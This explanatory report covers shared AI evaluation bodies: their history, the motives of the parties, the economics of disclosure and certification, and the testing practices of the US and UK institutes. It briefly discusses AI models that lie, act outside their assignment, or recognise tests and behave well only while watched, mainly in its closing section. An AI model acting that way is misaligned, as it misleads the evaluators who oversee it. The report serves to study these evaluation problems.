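# Purpose and Design of Shared AI Evaluation Bodies

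## What shared AI evaluation bodies are and why they are created

A shared AI evaluation body is an organisation or standing arrangement through which two or more developers or governments jointly fund, govern or carry out tests of AI systems. These bodies mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments and developers first committed to joint testing in November 2023. By December 2026, governments had a network of testing institutes, rival developers had a forum for safety work, and three of the largest developers were planning their own standards body.

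Other evaluators also test AI systems, but they differ from a shared body in who pays and who decides. A developer's own test team works inside one company, whose managers choose what it tests and what to tell outsiders about the results. A national institute similarly answers to one government. A hired auditor comes from outside, but one client selects it, pays it and can replace it. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have access much like an employee's. Accenture was already promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other firms under a separate business relationship, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A public leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a fixed set of questions, known as a benchmark. Its operator needs no agreement with anyone and usually has no more access to a model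 than a paying customer.

These boundaries are not always clear in practice. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Scale developed it through a partnership with CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). That partnership falls just outside the definition because it includes only one government and no frontier developer. A national institute does enter a shared arrangement when it tests alongside another institute. The British and American institutes began to do so under a memorandum of understanding, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

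### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for empirical assessments of a model's performance, capabilities or risks. According to the paper, the field rarely speaks of "testing" because engineers test a product against a specification and an intended purpose, and developers of general-purpose AI often ignore both.

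Capability evaluations measure what a system can do, especially in areas such as hacking or biology, where its abilities could cause great harm. The AI Security Institute describes several techniques. The one that needs the fewest resources is an automated set of questions, where a second AI model grades the answers against a rubric written by human experts. In agent evaluations, the model gets software tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts probe the model freely. Uplift studies test whether the model makes people better at a task by comparing people who use it with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring real danger, but they are slow and need careful design, so evaluators cannot run one for every risk.

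Behaviour evaluations test for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or taking actions outside the system's assignment. A model that recognises a test may behave well until the test ends, a problem that capability tests only partly share. Researchers told NPR that results often fail to predict what a system does in the real world. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research nevertheless thought such tests had produced strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

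In safeguard evaluations, evaluators act as attackers and try to get past the protections a developer puts around a model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. NPR also counts checks on a company's safety protocols as evaluations, though these are closer to audits because they examine an organisation rather than a model.

Every capability result depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance. They may reword the instructions, adjust how varied the model's answers are, train it further on similar tasks, remove or circumvent its safeguards, or build software that lets it search the internet and retry failed steps. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks when simply asked, and 60 once it has tools and several attempts. The first result is a poor guide to what a determined criminal could get from the model. Evaluators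 therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the testing was hurried. Elicitation can also inflate a result if evaluators tune their methods on the tasks they later score, so they use separate tasks for tuning and scoring. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit a model's full abilities.

Time matters for the same reason. According to the institute, a round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and full expert red teaming can take several weeks. Evaluators outside government often get less time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release and that it received four, NPR reported. SecureBio made the disclosure under a voluntary standard, according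 to which an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

### From Bletchley to the plans of autumn 2026

On 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies agreed on a statement about testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China was not among the countries. The statement makes developers responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments are responsible for the overall framework and for ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models built on their territory, before and after deployment. The governments also planned to work towards common methods and, in time, common standards, to lend each other staff, and to share results with the countries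 where a model would be deployed. These commitments are soft, since governments "plan" to do these things and share results only where they judge it safe, secure and appropriate.

The United Kingdom launched its own institute at the same summit. OpenAI and Anthropic began submitting models to the American institute in 2024, and in November of that year government institutes from several countries formed a network. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give the American centre access to models before release, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. Two months later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later The Information's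 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to proceed without government oversight. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The bodies and institutes that figure in this history are:

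- UK AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which carried the name AI Safety Institute until February 2025.
- CAISSI, the American testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026.
- The International Network, the group of government institutes founded in November 2024, since December 2025 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
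- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded.
- The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for the evaluators themselves.
- The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027.

### Why developers take part

The most obvious reason to create a shared evaluation body is cost. Good capability tests need biologists, security experts and a lot of computing power, and developers that work alone each pay for much the same resources. Hassabis wrote in his proposal that funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to attract talent and pay for large-scale testing (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The questions, grading and human comparison groups can be reused for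 many models, but elicitation depends on the model, so that part of the work has to be repeated for each one.

A developer's own safety tests lack credibility, however good or well funded they are, because the developer has an interest in the result and outsiders cannot tell whether a finding of no danger came from a rigorous test or a lax one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to a Washington Post report that Facebook had suppressed findings about harms from its own models. The AI Security Institute argues that outside evaluators gain legitimacy from their independence, including their independence in choosing which risks to examine. A shared body only partly solves this conflict of interest if the companies it tests also pay for it. According to NPR, even METR, a nonprofit evaluator that takes no payment from AI companies, has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with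 them because it relies on them for free computing power and access to unreleased models.

Some of the knowledge needed to evaluate AI models is unavailable to companies. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would help an attacker, an evaluator may need classified information about weapons and the people trying to build them. Government evaluators can use such information, which the AI Security Institute considers a distinct benefit of testing by state bodies. For this reason, Hassabis's plan has the new body work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security tests, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. Developers who cooperate can at least learn where their models pose risks that they could not identify themselves.

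By 2026 developers also wanted predictability. The White House had temporarily banned exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, over security concerns, and Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed wide releases under government pressure. In the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that Google was also talking to the government about each new model, and that doing this "in an ad hoc fashion isn't very sustainable". With a standing body and a fixed review period, a company would know in advance how long it must wait and what tests its models must pass. Hassabis expects prestige to help too, because needing to have its models tested would mark a laboratory as important.

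Critics give more weight to another motive, forestalling regulation. The Next Web interprets the agreements of May 2026 partly in this way, because several draft bills would have made evaluation compulsory and let the American centre impose conditions on releases, and companies could show cooperation before it became compulsory. The agreements gave the government no power to block a model, and a company could leave at any time. This interpretation is an inference from the companies' situation, and not all of their public positions fit it. Hassabis wants the tests to become a condition of entry to the US market once they have been shown to work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for a federal agency with legal power to stop unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier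 AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies also wanted federal oversight for their joint body at first, but dropped the idea after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. This evidence suggests that the leading developers are trying to help write the rules more than to escape them. That does not reassure their smaller rivals. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

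### Why governments take part

Governments are responsible for public safety but start with little knowledge of AI models, because the companies hold the models and employ most of the people who understand them. The American centre had fewer than 200 staff when it took on the models of five developers. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Cooperation with developers gives a government an early look at models it has no legal right to inspect, and cooperation with other governments divides work that few could afford alone. Countries without a frontier developer may only be able to cooperate with other governments. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases were delayed in 2026, governments that depend on American models appeared to be surprised, and the European Union opened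 talks with Washington about access.

Governments also want results they can compare. Two institutes may report different scores for the same model because one spent longer on elicitation, gave the model better tools or graded more strictly. Unless they agree on method, neither can use the other's findings, and nobody can say whether a new model is more dangerous than last year's. The Bletchley statement's plan for common methods addresses this problem. Three years later, private evaluators told NPR that there was still no standard for how they work with AI companies or what their reports contain.

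One reason to create shared evaluation bodies is to build public trust in AI safety, which the participants at Bletchley named as their shared objective. Citizens who had no part in a test may not trust its results, even if experts do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that the public would support regulation led only by an unrepresentative group of technical specialists, and they expect findings from evaluators in many countries to be more widely accepted. But a body created to reassure the public may do very little, because announcing it is already a way to respond to public worry. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum criticised the planned Standards Authority on these grounds, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern about risks by founding a new organisation.

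### The consortium proposal of 2023

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote the fullest early design for such a body, in the months around the Bletchley summit. They counted six known outside evaluators of large-scale AI risks in September 2023. Of the established ones, they credited only the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with a strong record of objective work. They found that the others had close ties to the laboratories whose models they tested. They also thought evaluators divided their work poorly. For example, evaluators might duplicate one another's work on deception while nobody studied how AI could concentrate economic and political power. Evaluators also had no common forum, definitions or reporting standards.

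Proponents' most important argument concerns a race to the bottom among evaluators. Suppose a law requires developers to get an accredited evaluator's approval before releasing a model, and lets them choose and pay the evaluator. Evaluators with lower standards make approval easier to get, so they win customers from stricter ones. An evaluator that finds a serious risk delays its client and may lose the contract, so evaluators look less hard and interpret ambiguous results in the developer's favor. As findings become rarer, scrutiny seems unnecessary, investment in evaluation methods falls, and raising an alarm becomes even harder. Adding evaluators would not solve this and could make it worse, because developers would have more to choose from.

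The proposed remedy was an international consortium to act as an intermediary between developers, independent evaluators and governments. It would set standards quickly, advise regulators and certify evaluators. Developers would apply to it before training a large model. Based mainly on the amount of computing power involved, the consortium would decide whether the model was a frontier system that needed continuous red teaming or one that evaluators could check with proven methods. It would also assign the evaluators, perhaps at fixed prices, so that developers could not shop around. Evaluators would compete on the quality of their research for a limited number of certificates for each type of risk. If an evaluator discovered a dangerous new ability, the consortium would quickly tell other evaluators and developers, much as security researchers share newly found software flaws, and could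 coordinate a pause in development.

Membership was the hard part because developers know the most about their models but also have the most to gain from lenient standards. The paper suggests that only members without a real or perceived conflict of interest could make decisions and write standards, while others would belong without these rights. It also warns that the consortium could turn into a lobbying group, lack any means of enforcement or fall behind the technology, and that some firms might join only to learn from the others. International reach was a further problem because an unsafe AI model released in one country can do damage in every country, whereas a country that admits falsely labelled organic food does not harm its neighbours' standards.

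No single organisation has taken on this role, but several of its tasks have found a home or at least a planned one.

| Task in the 2023 proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More evaluators | A few dozen organisations worldwide, many with ties to developers (NPR) |
| Reporting standards | Several evaluators follow AEF-1, a voluntary standard that covers test conditions and conflicts of interest (NPR) |
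| A link between the parties | Separate groups for developers, evaluators and governments |
| Certification of evaluators | Planned for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan) |
| Assignment of evaluators to models | No body does this |
| A coordinated pause | Hassabis's plan allows for an industry slowdown (Los Angeles Times) |

The empty place in the table matters most to the paper's argument. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected to set off a race to the bottom. The accord lacks the licensing law in their example, so companies do not yet need an auditor's approval to enter a market. If they ever do, the pressure to find a lenient auditor will grow.

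### Revelation or exchange

Most of the motives for creating these bodies require either revelation or exchange. Revelation means that somebody outside the developer learns a fact about an AI system and has reason to believe it. Credibility, public legitimacy and government preparedness all depend on this. Exchange means that participants trade findings, tests or access to models with one another. Lower costs, access to government expertise and common methods require only exchange, which can succeed completely even if nobody else learns anything. Either can serve the wish to forestall regulation, and a body that achieved neither might still forestall it for a while.

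The founders of these bodies have seldom had to choose between informing those who need test results and helping participants exchange information. One passage of the Bletchley statement includes both a promise to share test results with countries that may have nothing to offer in return and plans for staff exchanges and shared methods. The consortium of 2023 would have informed regulators and also passed warnings between competitors. But the two purposes can conflict. The public may need a finding that a company shared only on condition of secrecy, and rivals who receive a warning about a dangerous ability also learn that the ability is within reach.

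The membership, access and mandate of a shared evaluation body depend on which purpose it puts first. Membership covers who belongs and whether those who contribute nothing may still receive the findings. Access covers what evaluators may query, inspect or read, from the public product to a developer's internal records. The mandate defines the body's tasks and powers, which may be limited to measurement or also include certifying models and enforcing rules.

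## Revealing what AI systems can do

How well a shared evaluation body reveals what AI systems can do depends on what becomes known, who learns it and why they should believe it. An organization can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a government institute may find out exactly how well a model breaks into computers but tell only a few officials. A company may publicly announce that its model is safe without giving anyone a reason to believe it.

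A useful finding specifies the version of the model, the task, the time and tools the model had, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. Evaluators can turn safeguards off to test what the model can do, or leave them on to test what an ordinary user could get from it.

An evaluation body may share its findings with one government, rival developers or the public. For example, testers might find that a new model can break into most small companies' networks. A government that learns this privately can restrict exports or protect its own systems, but everyone else remains uninformed. Rival developers can check their own models for the same ability, or hurry to match it. If the finding is published, companies can repair their networks, customers can change suppliers, and independent researchers can look for mistakes in the test. But publication also informs rivals and foreign governments,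 and nobody can reverse it.

People may believe a finding because they can repeat the test, because the tester has no stake in the answer, or because the tester would face serious consequences for a false report. These reasons are not equally available to everyone. An official with a security clearance can read the full record of a classified test, while a citizen who hears only that the model "passed" has to trust the official.

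### Why developers might disclose voluntarily

In some markets, sellers reveal quality themselves, so no outside body is needed to do it. Grossman (1981) explained why in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, using boxes of apples as an example. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty.

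The general proof starts with a good seller and a bad seller who make the same vague claim. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they pay a price between the two true values. The good seller could earn more by proving its quality, so the vague claim was not its best choice. The same reasoning applies to the best of the remaining sellers, and so on down the scale, a process economists call unravelling. Unravelling applies even to a monopolist, because the pressure to disclose comes from buyers' suspicion, not from competitors.

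Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. If buyers can detect that something is missing, they adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume that the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by showing everything. Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer that withheld its hacking test results would look as if it had the worst results in the industry, so developers would publish theirs to avoid that impression.

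Disclosure usually costs something, however. Suppose that models' safety scores range evenly from 0 to 100, that customers pay a price equal to the score they expect, and that proving a score costs 10. If no developer proved its score, every model would sell for 50, the average. A developer with a score of 70 would gain by proving it, because it would keep 60 after paying the 10. Every other developer above 60 would gain too. The remaining scores would average only 30, so developers above 40 would disclose too, then those above 30, then those above 25. The process stops at 20, because scores below 20 average 10, and a developer with a score of exactly 20 gets 10 whether it discloses or not. The cut-off *t* solves *t* − 10 = *t*/2.

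*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows that if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, developers disclose only scores above twice the cost of proving them. If proof is free, everyone discloses, and if it costs 50 or more, nobody does. At a cost of 10, four fifths of developers disclose. The remaining fifth includes all those with the least safe models, and customers can't tell a score of 2 from a score of 19. If the score measures how well a model resists helping someone build a weapon, people most need to know about differences among these low scores.

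### Which premises fail for AI

Unravelling depends on many assumptions. Dranove and Jin (2010) list eight in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* and note that unravelling could stop if any one of them fails. Several of these assumptions look doubtful for AI.

**Buyers can check the claims.** Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can easily verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers. Many safety claims fall somewhere in between. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Both figures may well be right, but outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge how hard it was without OpenAI's questions.

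Grossman's answer for claims that buyers cannot check is a warranty. A carmaker that can't prove its cars are well built can promise to pay if they break down, and a fully covered buyer need not care about the quality. AI developers could similarly promise to pay for any harm their models cause. However, the victims of a cyberattack are often not the developer's customers, and they may never learn which model the attacker used. The damage from a catastrophe could also exceed everything the developer owns, so the promise might not fully cover the most serious harms.

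In Milgrom's model, the buyer notices when something is missing because he knows how many pieces of data the salesman has. Outsiders don't know how many tests an AI developer ran, so a company that ran 30 tests and published the 20 most flattering would look as open as one that ran only 20 and published them all.

**Sellers know their own quality.** *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) builds on a 1985 model by the economist Ronald Dye, in which only some sellers are informed about their product. Uninformed sellers have nothing to disclose, so buyers can no longer treat silence as proof of the worst quality. With the same safety scores and free disclosure, if half of all developers do not know their score, informed developers with scores below about 41 now stay silent. Their scores average about 21 and the uninformed developers' scores average 50, which brings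 the average for the whole silent group to about 41. An informed developer with a score below that gains nothing by disclosing it. Even if only one developer in ten is uninformed, informed developers hide scores below about 24.

This worry is realistic because developers learn what a model can do only as far as their elicitation succeeds. A developer that says it doesn't know whether its model could help make a weapon may be telling the truth or lying. According to Asseyer and Weksler, a certifier that maximises its own profit would create the same situation, in which some sellers are informed, others are not, and disclosure is only partial. A law that forces developers to publish everything they find could make the problem worse. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the results. An outside body that runs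 the tests avoids this problem because the developer can't prevent a finding by choosing not to look for it.

Whether an AI capability is desirable depends on who uses it. Hacking skill helps a company find flaws in its own software but is dangerous in the hands of a criminal. In August 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI gave transparency as its reason, and it did warn people, but it also let customers know that it had a very capable model. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence that developers would be as open about a danger with no commercial appeal.

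Market pressure leads sellers to disclose only if buyers care, pay attention and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. As Dranove and Jin note, restaurants rarely displayed their hygiene reports until regulators made them. Patients tend to believe that their own hospital is above average even when it discloses nothing. AI customers have an additional reason not to penalize companies that withhold information, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Sellers may also share an interest in keeping quiet. Even cigarette makers with less harmful brands were reluctant to discuss long-term harm, because doing so would have reduced demand for every brand. A finding that attackers can defeat every developer's safeguards would similarly reduce demand across AI companies.

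The theory still explains why a developer might publish good results that outsiders can check. A shared body can strengthen this incentive by making tests cheaper and more credible. But the theory gives much less reason to expect disclosure from a developer that has bad results or hasn't tested its systems.

### What a certifier gains by revealing little

If developers won't disclose enough on their own, a certifier could test their systems and publish the results, but its own interests would affect what it reveals. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a certifier that can find out a seller's true quality, sets a fee and chooses in advance what it will reveal. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

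The safety scores from the earlier example show why. Suppose a certifier can test models at no cost to itself, and its fee is the developers' only cost. If it publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is 25, which drives away every developer below 50 because the cut-off is twice the cost. If it announces only who passed, a pass mark of 60 means that models that pass average 80 and the rest average 30, so a pass is worth the difference, 50. With a pass mark of 5, the averages are 52.5 and 2.5, and a pass is still worth 50. The certifier can charge the same fee wherever it sets the mark, so it sets the mark very low to get more customers.

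| What the certifier publishes | Highest workable fee | Customers per 100 developers | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 25 (the most profitable) | 50 | 1,250 |
| Pass or fail, pass mark 60 | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Pass or fail, pass mark 5 | 50 | 95 | 4,750 |

The most profitable certificate therefore carries almost no information. Developers buy it because customers would assume the worst about a model without one. If some models would do their users more harm than good, the certifier would gain by failing them, because their presence lowers what customers pay for the rest. Buyers' attitudes to risk also matter. In Quesada and Peyrache's *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, which extends Lizzeri's model, a certifier cannot increase the total gains from trade when buyers are risk-neutral. The customers in the example are risk-neutral, since they pay for the average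 score, but a government worried about a rare disaster is not.

Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn. A developer whose model scores 95 dislikes a certificate that groups it with models scoring 10, so a competing certifier can win its business by offering a more exact grade. Once the developers of the best models leave, the old certificate is worth less, and the best of those who remain have a reason to leave too.

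This seems to contradict the race to the bottom that Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared, in which competition makes evaluators laxer. The conclusions differ because Lizzeri's certifiers measure quality accurately and commit to a rule that buyers know. If buyers don't know how strict each certifier is, or how many a developer consulted, competition can mislead them even when every certifier is honest. Suppose a model's true score is 50 and two evaluators each independently report 40 or 60 with equal probability. A developer that hires both and publishes only the higher score will publish a 60 three times out of four, and the average published score will be 55. Dranove and Jin report that economists have found such effects in credit ratings. They add that a certifier's concern for its reputation does not reliably solve the problem, since buyers may need a long time to tell an honest error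 from a deliberate one.

A certifier may give coarse grades to inform the public better, not just to protect its income. Harbaugh and Rasmusen consider a certifier that only wants to inform the public but can't make anyone take part. If certification costs 10, exact grading persuades only developers who score above 20 to apply. If the certifier instead gives a plain "pass" to scores from 10 to 20 and publishes exact scores above that, developers between 10 and 20 apply too, and the public learns more overall even though some differences are hidden. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also compared environmental labels in rich countries and found that only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact or finely divided grades, while all 5 mandatory ones did. They warn that governments may be more likely to make a label mandatory when the quality in question is easy to measure.

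The industry consortium MLCommons launched the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024 to measure how often chat models give harmful answers. It grades models as Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent. This scale is coarse, since two models graded Good may differ a lot, but a monopolist like Lizzeri's would have merged most of the grades. MLCommons is a nonprofit and has no reason to behave exactly like that monopolist. Its audience also has some experience of the models already, and Dranove and Jin cite work showing that certifiers reveal more when buyers have rough information of their own. The need to attract developers who volunteer their models may explain some of the coarseness, though evaluators can question a publicly available chat model without much help from its developer. Small differences in scores may also be noise. The grades are therefore poor evidence that MLCommons is hiding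 results for the developers' benefit, but customers still learn less from them than they would from the underlying scores.

### The American programme

An evaluation body can learn a lot without telling the public. One example is CAISI, the American testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, the centre's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover joint research as well as evaluations before and after release. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

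Developers frequently supply these models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the underlying ability. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. NIST lists among the aims a clear understanding "in government" of what AI can do and of the international competition. The main audience is therefore one government, whose officials have good reason to believe the results because they can watch the tests or run them.

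The centre published some of its findings at first. For example, it concluded that the Chinese model DeepSeek underperformed in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. In June 2026, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also said that White House officials had made the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements. The centre continued to test models internally.

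The government then restricted what outsiders could learn about the tests themselves. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) criticises a decision, reported in August, to keep the updated framework for voluntary testing secret. The public would not learn which companies it covers, what criteria evaluators use or who gets early access to models. Londoño accepts that officials should withhold details that could help an attacker, but sees no such reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model. People who don't know the criteria cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its developer had political connections. The same doubt arises when the government blocks a model. The argument is strong for criteria but weaker for individual results, because a detailed report of how a model broke into a network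 might help criminals even if it left out the code.

By November the centre's independence was in question as well. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials quoted anonymously in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Critics feared the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the small centre more attention and money. The centre also had no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The Associated Press does not report that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders cannot check for such changes when a body publishes nothing.

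The government did not necessarily use the information it was given. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and its results apparently had little influence on the decision. No law requires officials or developers to take CAISI's findings into account.

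CAISSI reveals little to the public for a different reason from Lizzeri's certifier. Congress funds it, so it earns nothing by flattering the companies it tests. The pressure on CAISSI came from elsewhere in the government. Dranove and Jin suggest isolating certifiers from sellers as a possible cure for bias, but note that other incentives remain, such as career concerns.

### What the British institute publishes

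UK AISI, the British institute, also works for a government first. It describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of AI risks, and it shares findings with allies, but it also publishes many of its results. In 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. People who defend computer networks could use this finding to estimate how long they had before attackers could use a new ability without a developer's safeguards.

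UK AISI's findings also reach the public through system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by the American centre. The British institute has more money and staff, which may explain part of the difference. The American centre may also have found flaws that it or the developers kept secret.

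On 1 December 2026, the institute published its work on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network took five months to build. A model had to obtain a scrambled copy of the research network administrator's password. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weakness. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released the model.

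| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If specialists who test frontier models can be this wrong about them, it is hard to assume that every developer knows its own model's score.

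Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* includes the test's weaknesses. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords, so the result shows what they can do once inside a network, but not whether they could have got in. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, the network was smaller than a real company's, and no security team was watching for intruders. The institute gave readers a reason to trust the rest of the report by publishing an error that made its main result less impressive.

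People could also act on the published findings. The National Cyber Security Centre advised British organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to install security updates on exposed systems within hours. The Centre expected open-weight models to reach the same ability during 2027. A confidential report could have led to similar advice, but organisations would have had to take that advice on trust.

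### Weak elicitation and suspicious models

The Jakarta Post quotes UK AISI's description of its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of most capability tests, because a success proves the ability but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. Chance adds uncertainty too. If a model succeeds in 12 of 12 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 78%. Likewise, a model that fails all 12 could still succeed up to 22% of the time, even without better elicitation.

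The amount of computing power a model may use is an important part of elicitation. Earlier in 2026, UK AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, for each attempt at an easier simulated attack called The Last Ones. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, performance was still improving at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised success rates. The model version also matters, since the same report gives 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos and only 3 for an earlier one.

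Tests with the same token budget can also differ greatly in cost. One such test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If a cheaper model had a 3% chance of success on each independent attempt, 71 attempts would give the attacker an almost 90% chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI also noted that it had not tuned its tests for the open models and might slightly understate their abilities. But it also acknowledges that its simulated networks lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so a success there may overstate what a model could do against a well-defended company.

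Scores can also be too high because a model saw the questions during training. Scale AI therefore kept the data for DualChem, its chemistry benchmark, out of models' reach. The company told FedScoop that it had tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark's 600 questions. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. They often answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Keeping the questions secret makes these figures more meaningful but harder to check, because outsiders cannot inspect what the models got wrong. A shared body could reduce this problem by letting several independent parties inspect the questions without publishing them.

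Evaluation is also harder when a model suspects it is being tested. In Milgrom's paper, news is neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so a rational person learns nothing from it. Suppose evaluators see a 20% chance that a model would misbehave if it had the opportunity. A well-behaved model passes their test 95% of the time, and a badly behaved one that doesn't suspect a test passes 50% of the time. A pass then lowers their estimate of the chance of bad behaviour from 20% to about 12%. But if a badly behaved model always recognises the test and also passes 95% of the time, the estimate stays at 20%, and repeating the test doesn't help.

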